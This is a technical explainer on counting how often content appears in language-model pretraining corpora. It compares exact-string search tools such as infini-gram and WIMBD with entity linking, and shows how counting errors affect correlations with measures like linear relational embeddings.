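# How to measure how often content appeared in a language model's pretraining corpus

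## What it means to count content in a pretraining corpus

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and most of the information about the world that it can later output comes from there. Models tend to do better on content that appears more often in this corpus. Researchers who want to explain what a model has learned, or how it represents that information, therefore often begin by counting how many times the relevant content appears in the corpus.

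How often content appears in a corpus depends on what counts as an occurrence. To count mentions of Georgia, the country in the Caucasus, a researcher has to decide what to do about the American state of the same name, whether to include the country's own name for itself, Sakartvelo, and whether an article that two websites carry counts once or twice. Some researchers count exact strings of characters, some count entities under all their names, and some try to count statements of a fact, whatever the wording.

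### How text reaches a model

A corpus consists of documents, such as web pages, books, scientific articles and code files. Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokenizers split text differently, so the number of tokens in a corpus depends on which one is used. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used a general-purpose word splitter and counted 286 billion tokens in the 211 million documents of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used their models' tokenizer and counted 334 billion in the same collection.

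A model trains on sequences of a fixed length, which is 2,048 tokens for Pythia. The training code lays documents end to end and cuts the result at regular intervals, so a long document spans several sequences and a short one shares a sequence with unrelated documents. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that Pythia's sequences have no token marking where a document ends. The model can use words from one document when it predicts words in the next. By contrast, the recipe in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) splits only the documents that are too long, packs the pieces into sequences and fills the leftover space with padding. Where the cuts fall therefore depends on the training run and cannot be determined from the corpus alone.

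The model processes sequences in batches. After each batch, the training code adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Each adjustment is one training step. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. The code also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, with 144 at even intervals of 1,000 steps and ten more from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest. A researcher who knows which batches came before a checkpoint can compute a cumulative count, the number of times some content had appeared in training by that point.

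A model may not learn from all the text in its pretraining corpus. The standard Pythia models stopped training after about 300 billion tokens, so they never saw roughly a tenth of the Pile. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone counting content to use their data loaders, the code that feeds batches to the model. Models can also see text without learning from it. The training code for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for sequences in which a run of 1 to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row. It still feeds these sequences to the model but excludes them from the loss used to update the weights. In the controlled OLMo 2 training run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), this filter caught 43 sequences of text that the experimenters had planted. These included the only sequence from each of two documents that appeared once, so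 a corpus count would record one occurrence of each document even though the model never learned from either.

### Why open corpora matter

Counting requires access to the corpus, and the developers of the strongest models do not publish theirs. Even a public corpus may differ slightly from the one a model was trained on. Elazar and colleagues list ten large corpora alongside well-known models, but they pair the exact version they examined with a model trained on it for only three of them (C4, an English part of the multilingual mC4, and the Pile).

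Much of the research on frequency therefore uses one of two corpora and the models trained on it. The Pile was used to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters from 2021, and Pythia, a suite of 16 models that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study. Dolma, a corpus of around two trillion tokens, was used to train the early OLMo models. Counts can be more precise for OLMo than for GPT-J. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) could rebuild OLMo's batches and count over the data each checkpoint had been trained on, but they had no such batches for GPT-J and had to count over the entire Pile.

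*Paloma* (2023) explains that models train on concatenations of documents, so a researcher who wants to reproduce the training order has to reproduce the same concatenations as well as the order of the documents. EleutherAI solved this for Pythia by publishing a pre-shuffled version of the Pile on Hugging Face. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used that version to train small models under controlled conditions.

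More material has become available since. *OLMoTrace* (2025) puts the pretraining data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at 3.1 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released every stage, checkpoint and data point of its next generation of models, and the paper lists Marin and Apertus as other fully open projects. Researchers now use these releases to study how models learn during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) covers 26 checkpoints for each of four OLMo 2 models, including one every 1,000 steps over the first 10,000. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that public checkpoints and public data together have made it possible to study training systematically. They also warn that most of the resulting evidence is correlational,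 because retraining a large model on altered data costs so much.

### Facts and linear relational embeddings

A researcher can use a count to explain something only by comparing it with a measurement of the model. Much of the research makes this comparison for facts written as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" becomes (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), and "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" becomes (Georgia, capital city, Tbilisi). Triples with the same relation form a group, and the most important measurement below applies to the whole group.

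It comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. As a model processes a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token at every one of its layers. Take the hidden state *s* at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. Take also the hidden state *o* at the end of the prompt in the last layer, from which the model reads off its next word. Many layers of complicated, non-linear computation lie between the two. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a much simpler rule could imitate that computation for every musician at once:

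LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

This is a linear relational embedding, or LRE. *W* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed list of numbers, which makes the map affine. To find *W*, they measured how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly (the Jacobian) and averaged the result over eight example subjects from the relation. The term *b* is the average of *o* − *Ws*. The matrix underestimated how strongly *o* responds to *s*, so they multiplied it by a constant β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

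Two scores then measure how well the LRE imitates the full model. One is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which both produce the same next token, whether or not that token is correct.

Causality tests whether the LRE can be used to steer the model. For example, the model predicts "guitar" for the singer Cat Stevens. Subtracting Miles Davis's final state from Stevens's and multiplying the difference by an approximate inverse of *W* gives an edit to Davis's representation. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts that Davis plays the guitar.

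Scores vary widely between relations. On GPT-J, the relation between a country and its capital scores 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.99 for causality. The relation between a company and its chief executive scores 0.06 and 0.31, although the model names dozens of chief executives correctly. Across 47 relations, a little under half had faithfulness above 0.6. Newer models also show a wide spread. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness on Olmo 3 7B of 0.875 for capitals and 0.075 for people's fathers. Frequency is supposed to help explain why some relations are so much more linear than others.

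Causality is usually the safer of the two scores. Merullo and colleagues prefer it because an early checkpoint often predicts the same word for nearly every subject, and an LRE that repeats that word scores misleadingly high on faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues found an extreme case. Two relations about the years of presidents' births and elections at first scored 1.000 because the tokenizer separates a year from the space before it, so the model and the LRE were both predicting a bare space. After a correction, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. With the two faulty values, the study's main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

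Both scores use only the first token of the answer, which is a problem when different answers start with the same token. The 69 universities in Hernandez and colleagues' data have only 37 distinct first tokens for GPT-J, because many of their names begin with "University of".

### Five documents about Georgia

The following corpus is invented and small enough to count by hand. The task is to find how often the pair Georgia (the country) and Tbilisi appears in it.

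- D1: "Georgia is a country in the Caucasus. Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia."
- D2: "Georgia beat Florida, and Georgia fans celebrated."
- D3: an exact copy of D1.
- D4: "Sakartvelo's largest city is Tbilisi."
- D5: a long document that names Georgia the country once at its start and Tbilisi once near its end. The training code cuts it into several sequences, and the two names land in different ones.

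| What one counts | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the string "Georgia" | 7 | two each in D1, D2 and D3, one in D5 |
| Documents with the string "Georgia" | 4 | D1, D2, D3, D5 |
| Mentions of the country under any name | 6 | two each in D1 and D3, one each in D4 and D5 |
| Pair, by string and document | 3 | D1, D3, D5 |
| Pair, by string and sequence | 2 | D1, D3 |
| Pair, by string and sequence, without the copy | 1 | D1 |
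| Pair, by entity and document | 4 | D1, D3, D4, D5 |

The string count of seven is close to the count of six mentions partly by luck. Two of the seven strings refer to an American team, and the string count misses the one mention of the country as Sakartvelo. The country's surface frequency under the name "Georgia" is therefore five, and its entity frequency is six. The missed mention offsets one of the two wrongly included strings, so the totals differ by only one.

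Any count from one to four is defensible for the pair. Someone who cares about what the model could connect in a single pass will leave out D5, because the two names never reach the model together. Someone who thinks a copied page adds no new information will leave out D3. For the fact that Tbilisi is the capital, only D1 and D3 certainly count, because D4 is about the largest city and the description of D5 doesn't guarantee that it says how the two places are related.

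The count of two also assumes that each short document has a sequence to itself. Under Pythia's packing, D1 to D4 would fit into a single sequence many times over. If all four landed in the same sequence, the count of sequences containing both strings would be one. If only D2 and D4 shared a sequence, a string search would count Georgia and Tbilisi as co-occurring, even though the strings came from a football result and a separate sentence about Sakartvelo.

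### When a counting error matters

Whether such differences matter depends on how researchers use the count, and they usually use it to compute a correlation. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks, so it depends only on how each quantity orders the items. A partial correlation is the correlation between two quantities after removing from each the part that a third quantity predicts.

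Merullo and colleagues report Pearson correlations between counts and causality. Rohweder and colleagues report Spearman correlations and controlled for other quantities to check whether their main result held up. For example, controlling for the average number of subjects that share an answer raised one correlation from 0.736 to 0.757.

In studies like these, each data point is a relation, because an LRE belongs to a relation. The relation's count is an average over its subject-object pairs. The correlations therefore rest on 24 points in one study and 28 in the other. The counts range widely. Merullo and colleagues report that in the Pile, the name of Will Smith's mother occurs 48 times and "Australia" about 3.6 million times. A few very common names would dominate an analysis of the raw counts, so it makes sense to take the logarithm of each count first.

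The logarithm has a convenient consequence. Suppose a tool misses the same fraction of the mentions of every item and finds only a share *a* of them. Then each observed count is *a* times the true one, and

log(*a* × count) = log *a* + log(count)

If a tool misses the same fraction of co-occurrences for every relation, the correlation between log count and causality score doesn't change, because every log count shifts by the same amount. For example, four invented relations have pairs that co-occur 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 times on average, and causality scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The base-10 logarithms of the counts are 3, 4, 5 and 6, and their Pearson correlation with the scores is exactly 1. A tool that misses half of each relation's co-occurrences lowers each logarithm by about 0.30, and the correlation is still 1.

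Counting errors can change a threshold even when they don't change a correlation. Merullo and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo needs about 1,000 co-occurrences before it forms a good LRE. A tool that misses half of all co-occurrences would put that threshold at 500. Two studies can therefore agree on a correlation but publish thresholds that shouldn't be compared, because one counted documents and the other counted sequences.

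Real errors are sometimes close to this harmless kind. Merullo and colleagues plotted co-occurrence counts by sequence against counts by document, and the points lay almost on a straight line (*r* = 0.99) with a slope of 0.94. The argument is weaker for rare items, because researchers often add one to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and the shift is then not quite constant. Losing half the mentions lowers the base-10 logarithm by 0.30 at a count of 1,000 but by only 0.26 at a count of 10. The Spearman correlation is unaffected because the order of the items stays the same.

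Errors that differ from item to item, however, can greatly weaken a correlation. In the earlier example, if the tool counts three of the four relations correctly but ambiguous names inflate the rarest from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the logarithms become 6, 4, 5 and 6, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.13.

For errors that scatter at random there is a formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman (of the rank correlation) published in 1904. Treat the observed log count as the true log count plus an error. An error that has nothing to do with the true count or with the model's score adds nothing to what the count and the score have in common, but it does widen the spread of the counts. Pearson's formula divides by that spread, so the correlation shrinks:

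observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the count)

Reliability is the variance of the true log counts divided by the variance of the observed ones, so a perfect count has a reliability of 1. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the counts have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.8, or about 0.72. At a reliability of 0.5, it is about 0.57. Noise in the causality score lowers the observed correlation in the same way, so if that score also has a reliability of 0.8, the 0.72 becomes 0.64.

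This makes counting methods harder to compare. If one method gives a correlation of 0.80 and another gives 0.72, the first may be counting what the model learns from, or both may measure the same quantity, the second with more noise. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an estimate of each method's reliability, for instance from a sample of matches checked by hand.

The formula also assumes that the error is random, but errors from names are often systematic. Counting more text does not remove the extra matches that the American state adds to "Georgia". The model may also confuse things that share a name. Rohweder and colleagues found that Olmo 3's top associations with the actor Barry Sobel included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit a rabbi called Henry Sobel. A shared name could therefore both inflate a count and lower the model's score, which would reduce the measured correlation more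 than the formula predicts. The correlation can also come out too high. If a tool misses variant spellings mainly for obscure places, and the model handles those places badly anyway, the undercount makes frequency look like a better explanation than it is.

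## The case for counting exact strings

The simplest way to count mentions of the country Georgia is to count the string "Georgia", although this includes the American state and misses the country's Georgian name, Sakartvelo. Researchers who count strings accept these errors because the search involves no judgment about meaning, so anyone who runs the same query on the same corpus with the same matching rules gets the same number. A program that identifies which Georgia a sentence refers to makes its own errors, and a newer version can give a different count.

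Counting strings is also fast, even in trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts a string of any length in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus in about 20 milliseconds. Earlier work had estimated how well known a person or place was from visits to its Wikipedia page. Liu and colleagues suggest that how often the name appears in a very large corpus may be a better measure.

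Their other argument is that counts can predict the next token, which is what a language model is trained to do. Infini-gram's *Python Package* gives an example from the Pile's validation set, a small sample held back from training. "Natural language" occurs there 257 times and is followed by "processing" 76 times, so the count-based probability that "processing" comes next is 76/257, or about 0.30.

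Liu and colleagues tested how well such counts predict text. For each token in a sample of held-out text, they found the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the Pile's training data, then used the tokens that followed it there to estimate the probability of the next token. The true next token got a probability above one half in 47% of cases. This figure was 29% with only the four preceding tokens as context, and above 75% when at least 15 preceding tokens matched.

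The counts don't reproduce what a model learns, though. When Meta's Llama 2 models gave the true next token a very low probability, the counts predicted it correctly more than 20% of the time, so the two methods succeed on partly different tokens. Counting did poorly on facts, such as the first token of a name, which Liu and colleagues attribute to too little context. A model can also learn from sentences that state the same fact in other words, which exact matching misses.

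In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) altered the words in test items and found that models rely on overlap between an item's words and the pretraining data. They had expected this for tasks that require practical use of language, but also found it, more weakly, for tasks about grammar and other formal knowledge.

### How infini-gram looks up a string

Infini-gram stores the corpus as a list of token ids, the numbers a tokenizer gives to its tokens. It also stores a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

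Suppose the whole corpus is "the capital of Georgia is the largest city of Georgia" and every word is one token. The ids run from 1 to 7 in alphabetical order (capital, city, Georgia, is, largest, of, the), and 0 marks the end. The corpus is then

7 1 6 3 4 7 5 2 6 3 0

Sorting the eleven positions by the ids that start there gives this table:

| Row | Position in the corpus | Text from there on | Token just before |
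|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | (end) | Georgia |
| 2 | 2 | capital of Georgia is … | the |
| 3 | 8 | city of Georgia (end) | largest |
| 4 | 10 | Georgia (end) | of |
| 5 | 4 | Georgia is the … | of |
| 6 | 5 | is the largest … | Georgia |
| 7 | 7 | largest city of … | the |
| 8 | 9 | of Georgia (end) | city |
| 9 | 3 | of Georgia is … | capital |
| 10 | 1 | the capital of … | (end) |
| 11 | 6 | the largest city … | is |

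The second column is the suffix array. All occurrences of a string sit in neighboring rows, so counting the string means finding the first and last of them. To count "of Georgia", the program starts in the middle, at row 6. That row begins with "is", which sorts before "of", so any match must be further down. It tries row 9, which matches, then row 8, which also matches, and then row 7, which begins with "largest" and also sorts before "of", so the first match is row 8. A second search finds that the last match is row 9, so the count is two.

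Each step of the search halves the number of rows left, so searching a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps, and the size of the corpus hardly affects the time. The search also gives the position of every match, so a researcher can open the documents and check what the string refers to.

The drawback is the size of the index. Each token takes two bytes for its id and five for its entry in the suffix array, so an index of the Pile's 383 billion Llama 2 tokens takes about 2.7 terabytes, roughly twice the size of the text itself. Two-byte ids also limit the tokenizer's vocabulary to 65,536 tokens.

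### A smaller index that searches backwards

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce the storage with an FM-index, a structure from 2000 that geneticists often use to search DNA. An FM-index keeps a compressed copy of the last column of the table above and a small share of the positions. It can rebuild the text from these, so it doesn't store the text separately.

The program searches from the end of the string to its beginning. To count "capital of Georgia", it starts with the rows that begin with "Georgia", which are rows 4 and 5. Both have "of" in the last column, so "of Georgia" occurs twice. The program then finds the rows that begin with "of Georgia". Because of how the table is sorted, the nth "of" in the last column corresponds to the nth row that begins with "of", which leads the program to rows 8 and 9. Their last column contains "city" and "capital", so "capital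 of Georgia" occurs once.

Infini-gram mini works on bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, rather than tokens. Its index of the Pile takes 0.59 terabytes, and across all the corpora Xu and colleagues indexed, the index is 44% of the size of the text. By the time they published the paper in November 2025, they had indexed 83 terabytes of web text, which took 99 days on a single machine.

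Searches are slower in exchange. The program reads from disk at each step as it works backwards through the string, so longer strings take longer. A string of up to ten bytes takes at most 0.4 seconds in any of the corpora timed, but one of 1,000 bytes takes 25 seconds in DCLM, a web corpus of 17 terabytes. Infini-gram takes about 20 milliseconds for strings of 1 to 1,000 tokens.

Xu and colleagues used the tool to find test questions that had leaked into web text, and exact strings are the right thing to count for this problem. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. In the published version, the share of contaminated questions reaches 74.2% for GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

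### WIMBD and batch search

Elazar and colleagues released their tools under the name WIMBD, short for What's In My Big Data. One part uses the search engine Elasticsearch to build an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. To count the documents that contain two words, the program counts those that appear in both words' lists. Three of the five invented documents contain both "Georgia" and "Tbilisi", so the document count is three. Elazar and colleagues note that indexing a very large corpus can take days, that keeping the index running is costly, and that the search finds only exact matches.

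The other part of WIMBD passes over the whole corpus and tallies every string of a given length. A large corpus has too many different ten-word strings to keep a separate tally for each in memory, so the program uses a table with a fixed number of slots and a hash function that assigns each string to a slot. Each time a string comes up, the program adds one to its slot. Strings assigned to the same slot share a tally, so a count can be too high but never too low.

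A table that is too small can also distort other results. To estimate how many different words a corpus contains, the program marks a slot for each word and counts the marked slots. For The Stack, a corpus of computer code, the estimate was 4,294,966,820 words, which is 476 short of 2³², a natural size for such a table. This suggests that nearly every slot was full and that the true number is higher. Elazar and colleagues describe these estimates as lower bounds.

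None of these indexes records when a model was trained on a document. To get cumulative counts for each checkpoint, Merullo and colleagues wrote a tool called batch search, which scans the tokenized batches in training order and records where each term on a list appears. It counts a co-occurrence whenever two of the terms appear in the same training sequence. Searching the roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for about 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors.

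Batch search takes more computation than an index. Liu and colleagues built their index of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors, or roughly 256 processor-days, and researchers can then query it any number of times. The batch search took about 900 processor-days, and a researcher who adds a name to the list has to scan the corpus again. Batch search makes sense mainly for a study that needs counts at several points in training or by training sequence.

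### What "exact" leaves open

Two exact searches for the same name can return different counts because each tool has its own rules for what matches. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its online service, explains that the program tokenizes the query and finds only matches that line up with token boundaries. A search for "a" therefore counts the word "a" with a space before it, not every letter *a*. The query "University of Washington" becomes three tokens, each of which includes the space before the word. If the name comes directly after a bracket or at the start of a line, its first token can differ, and the search then misses it.

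Infini-gram mini can overcount. According to its *API Endpoint*, a query can end at any character, even in the middle of a word, so a search for "Niger" also counts every "Nigeria" and "Nigerian". Adding a space after "Niger" excludes these, but it also excludes "Niger" before a comma or a period. Searching by token can still count "Nigeria" if the tokenizer splits it into pieces and the first ones spell "Niger".

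Letter case also affects the count. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, so "Georgia" doesn't match "GEORGIA" in a headline or "georgia" in a web address. This helps separate names from ordinary words, such as Turkey from turkey, except where the ordinary word starts a sentence. By default, Elasticsearch converts text to lower case before indexing it, so it counts the two together. Merullo and colleagues don't specify how batch search handled case or leading spaces, so anyone repeating the count has to find these rules in their published code.

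The choice of tokenizer also changes the counts. Infini-gram has indexed the same 13 million Dolma documents twice, yielding 9.2 billion tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 8.0 billion with OLMo's, a difference of 14%. Before comparing GPT-J's output with the Pile, Liu and colleagues built a second index of the corpus with GPT-J's tokenizer, because their Llama 2 index counted different tokens from the ones GPT-J uses.

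These differences do the most harm when they affect some names more than others, as when a search for "Niger" also counts every mention of "Nigeria". A researcher can reduce these errors by searching for each variant separately (with and without a leading space, in capitals, before punctuation) and reading a sample of the matches.

### Searching for two strings at once

The measurements of facts in the first section require co-occurrence counts, which the online tools handle least well. Infini-gram mini accepts only one string at a time. Infini-gram accepts several, joined by AND and OR, but by default it counts a pair only if the two strings are at most 100 tokens apart. In the Pile's validation set, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" co-occur 6 times within that limit and 14 times within 1,000 tokens.

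The online service limits windows to 1,000 tokens, about half the length of a Pythia training sequence, so it can't count every pair that appeared together in a training sequence. Infini-gram's Python package, which runs on a researcher's own machine, doesn't have this limit.

A second default matters more for common names. To count a pair, the program has to go through the occurrences of both strings. If a string occurs more than 50,000 times, the program takes a random sample of its occurrences and estimates the count from that. The documentation of the Python package shows how far off the estimate can be, with the words "this" and "that" in the Pile's validation set:

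| Occurrences examined per word, at most | Co-occurrence count |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (the default) | 982,128 (estimate) |
| 500,000 (the most the online service allows) | 430,527 (estimate) |
| 2,000,000 | 480,107 (exact) |

The default estimate is about twice the true count, and larger even than the number of times "this" occurs in the data (739,845). The online service's best setting comes within about 10% of the true count.

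A sample can also miss every co-occurrence. Infini-gram warns users that a simple query such as "birds AND oil" may return zero. Suppose a program searches for "Australia" together with an equally common name and samples each name independently. "Australia" occurs about 3.6 million times in the Pile, so a sample of 50,000 contains one in 72 of its occurrences. The chance that the samples include both halves of a given co-occurrence is then 1 in 72 × 72, or 1 in 5,184. If the two names co-occur 2,000 times, the samples will contain 0.4 of these co-occurrences on average, and about two searches in three will find none.

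This error affects the most common names but not rare ones. Adding one to each count before taking the logarithm would then put a very common pair at the bottom of the scale, next to pairs that never co-occur. The service marks such results as approximate, and a study that uses AND queries should report how many of its counts are marked approximate.

The OR operator is useful for names with several forms. Infini-gram applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention, so "Georgia OR Sakartvelo AND Tbilisi" finds text where either name for the country appears near "Tbilisi".

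### Which corpora have an index

In June 2026, infini-gram's online service offered 13 indexes. They cover the data of OLMo 2 and OLMoE (a smaller Ai2 model), as well as DCLM, Dolma 1.7, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. The full-size indexes all use Llama 2's tokenizer, including those for the OLMo models. None of the indexes covered Olmo 3, but Ai2 has released Olmo 3's data, so a researcher can build an index with the Python package or scan the data directly.

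An index can also contain more than pretraining data. The index for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 holds 4,611 billion tokens, of which 4,575 billion are from the pretraining mix. The rest come from later stages, including the examples that taught the model to follow instructions. They make up less than 1% of the total, but they could substantially raise the count of a rare string that appears in them. A researcher can use the index of the pretraining mix alone, or query the later data separately and subtract its counts if both indexes use the same tokenizer.

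Infini-gram mini covers the Pile, DCLM and the January to July 2025 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Counts from the snapshots show how common a name is on the web. Developers filter such pages heavily before training, so these counts are only a rough guide to what any one model was trained on.

### Word frequencies as a summary of a whole corpus

A proposal from 2026 takes the string view further and summarizes an entire corpus by how often each word occurs in it. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare these frequencies with the word frequencies of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy, or UCE:

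UCE(*Q*, *P*) = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word *w*, *P*(*w*) is the same share in the corpus, and the sum runs over all words in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark consists of "energy" and "plant" in equal numbers. The UCE is 10 bits if each makes up one in 1,024 words of a corpus, and 12 bits if each makes up one in 4,096. A lower value means the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus.

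Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora, using the same training recipe. On all ten benchmarks they compared, lower UCE went with higher accuracy. This pattern doesn't simply reflect the general quality of the corpora, because C4, the oldest of the three used at the largest size, beat the newer and more carefully filtered DCLM and FineWeb-Edu on two benchmarks and had a lower UCE on both.

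Corpora differ in many ways besides their words, so Kim and colleagues also varied the UCE within one corpus. They ranked DCLM's documents by how much each one raised or lowered the UCE for seven benchmarks, kept the best 20, 40, 60 or 80%, and trained a model on 70 billion tokens from each selection and from the unfiltered corpus. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly as the UCE fell (*r* = −0.997), by about 14 percentage points per bit. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

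This is better evidence than the comparison between corpora, but it doesn't isolate word frequency. The filter keeps or drops whole documents, so it also changes the mix of topics and styles, and a model may benefit from that instead. On FineWeb-Edu, the same filter gained only about 8 points per bit.

Kim and colleagues counted words so that tokenization wouldn't affect the comparison. They strip punctuation and split at spaces but keep capital letters. The measure works best for languages that put spaces between words, and it failed to rank models on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. It also doesn't capture which words appear together. A corpus that always mentions Georgia and Tbilisi in the same sentence gets the same score as one that mentions them just as often but never in the same document.

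## The case for counting entities under all their names

An article about the American football player Josh Allen calls his team "the Buffalo Bills", then "Buffalo", then "the team". It later uses "Buffalo" for the city in New York. A search for "Buffalo Bills" finds one of the three references to the team. A search for "Buffalo" finds two of them but also wrongly counts the reference to the city.

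Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) use this article in *LMEnt* to argue that a count for the Bills should include all three references and leave out the city. They cite growing evidence that models organize knowledge around the names of entities (people, places, organizations and other particular things) rather than single tokens. On this view, a sentence about how many playoff games "the team" won can teach a model something about the Bills even though it doesn't name them. Entity frequency measures how much of the training text is about the entity, whereas a string count measures how common a name is.

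Counting an entity under all its names is difficult. Researchers have added up the counts of its known names, run programs that work out which entity a name refers to, and in one case annotated nearly every reference in a corpus, including pronouns.

### Adding up the names

The method that takes the least work is to list an entity's names, count each as a string and add the results. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, which tests whether models can identify which of two countries is larger, counts variants such as "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." this way. The paper uses an adapted version of batch search, the tool that scans training batches in order, so every total is a cumulative count up to a given checkpoint.

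Among 215 countries and territories, some have hundreds of millions of mentions in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, while many are rarely mentioned. China has 441 million mentions and Luxembourg 6.8 million, and no reasonable change to the list of names would close that gap. Germany (216.5 million) and France (211.6 million) differ by about 2%, so adding or removing one name for either country could reverse their order.

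Adding names fixes an undercount, but it doesn't exclude other things that share a name with the entity. In the five invented documents about Georgia, adding "Sakartvelo" raises the total from seven to eight. Only six of those eight mentions refer to the country, and the other two refer to an American team, so the extra name makes the total less accurate. The entity-comparison study describes no step for separating such cases, which probably matters little for Luxembourg but a good deal for Georgia or Jordan.

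Longer lists of names produce more false matches. Wikidata, a free database that gives each entity an identifier and a set of aliases, lists "City of Light" and "The Queen City" for Buffalo, New York. But most writers who use "City of Light" mean Paris, and Cincinnati is also called "The Queen City". Names can also contain other names. "United States" occurs inside "United States of America", so a program that adds the counts for both strings counts some mentions twice unless it looks for the longest name first.

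### Linking names to entities

An entity linker is a program that finds names in text and uses the surrounding words to match each one to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used one in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) to study whether a model's ability to answer a question depends on how many training documents are relevant to it.

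They ran DBpedia Spotlight, an entity linker from 2011, over 2.1 terabytes of text in five corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia, OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users linked to) and the English part of ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM models. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

Kandpal and colleagues then ran the same linker on questions from two standard test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. One question is "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy" as accepted answers. They gave the linker the question and all its answers as one text, because the extra words made it more accurate. They took the most common entity among the answers, here Florence. If a question named several entities, they kept the one that co-occurred most often with the answer, here Dante. This rule picks the largest available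 count, so questions that name many entities tend to get generous counts. The final count is the number of documents on both Dante's list and Florence's.

These counts correlated closely with accuracy. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. A retraining test suggests that the link is causal. Counts of all documents that mention Dante, or all that mention Florence, also correlated with accuracy, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

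To check the pipeline, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and read one counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The remaining 40% is not the linker's error rate, because a document can mention both Dante and Florence without discussing his birth. If the share of useful documents is the same for rare and common facts, it hardly affects a correlation with log counts. The check can't show whether this is so, because it reports only an average over all questions.

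The same pipeline also produced similar rankings of facts across corpora. Between any two of the five corpora, the rank correlation of the counts for TriviaQA questions was between 0.87 and 0.97. This gives some support to using an open corpus in place of a secret one, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they scaled up counts from OpenWebText to estimate those for GPT-3. Some of the agreement may come from the linker, though, because if it links a name to the wrong entity in one corpus, it will probably do the same in the others.

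### What linkers miss

Newer linkers use language models themselves. Ayoola, Tyagi and colleagues (2022), in *ReFinED*, describe one that compares each mention with up to 30 candidate entities. It scores a candidate on three things:

- how well its types in Wikidata, such as "instance of: song", fit the types that the program predicts from the context
- how closely its short description matches the mention in context
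- how often the name refers to that entity in general

The program can also decide that no candidate fits.

When Ayoola and colleagues removed the third item, a measure of popularity, accuracy fell by at least five points on a test set full of popular entities and rose by 1.2 points on one with more rare entities. A linker that relies on popularity will attribute some mentions of obscure people to famous people with the same name. The resulting count partly reflects an earlier estimate of which entities are common, which is a problem when researchers use the count to test whether being common explains what a model has learned.

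Accuracy also varies with the kind of text. ReFinED's F1 score averaged 61.9 across eight test sets. F1 combines the share of a program's links that are right with the share of the true links it finds, and 100 is perfect. The scores ranged from 42.0 on one set of news items to 84.0 on another, with tweets at 50.7. Most errors seem to arise in finding the mentions. On a set of MSNBC news stories, ReFinED scored 94.1 when it was given the mentions and only had to identify them, but 71.8 when it also had to find them.

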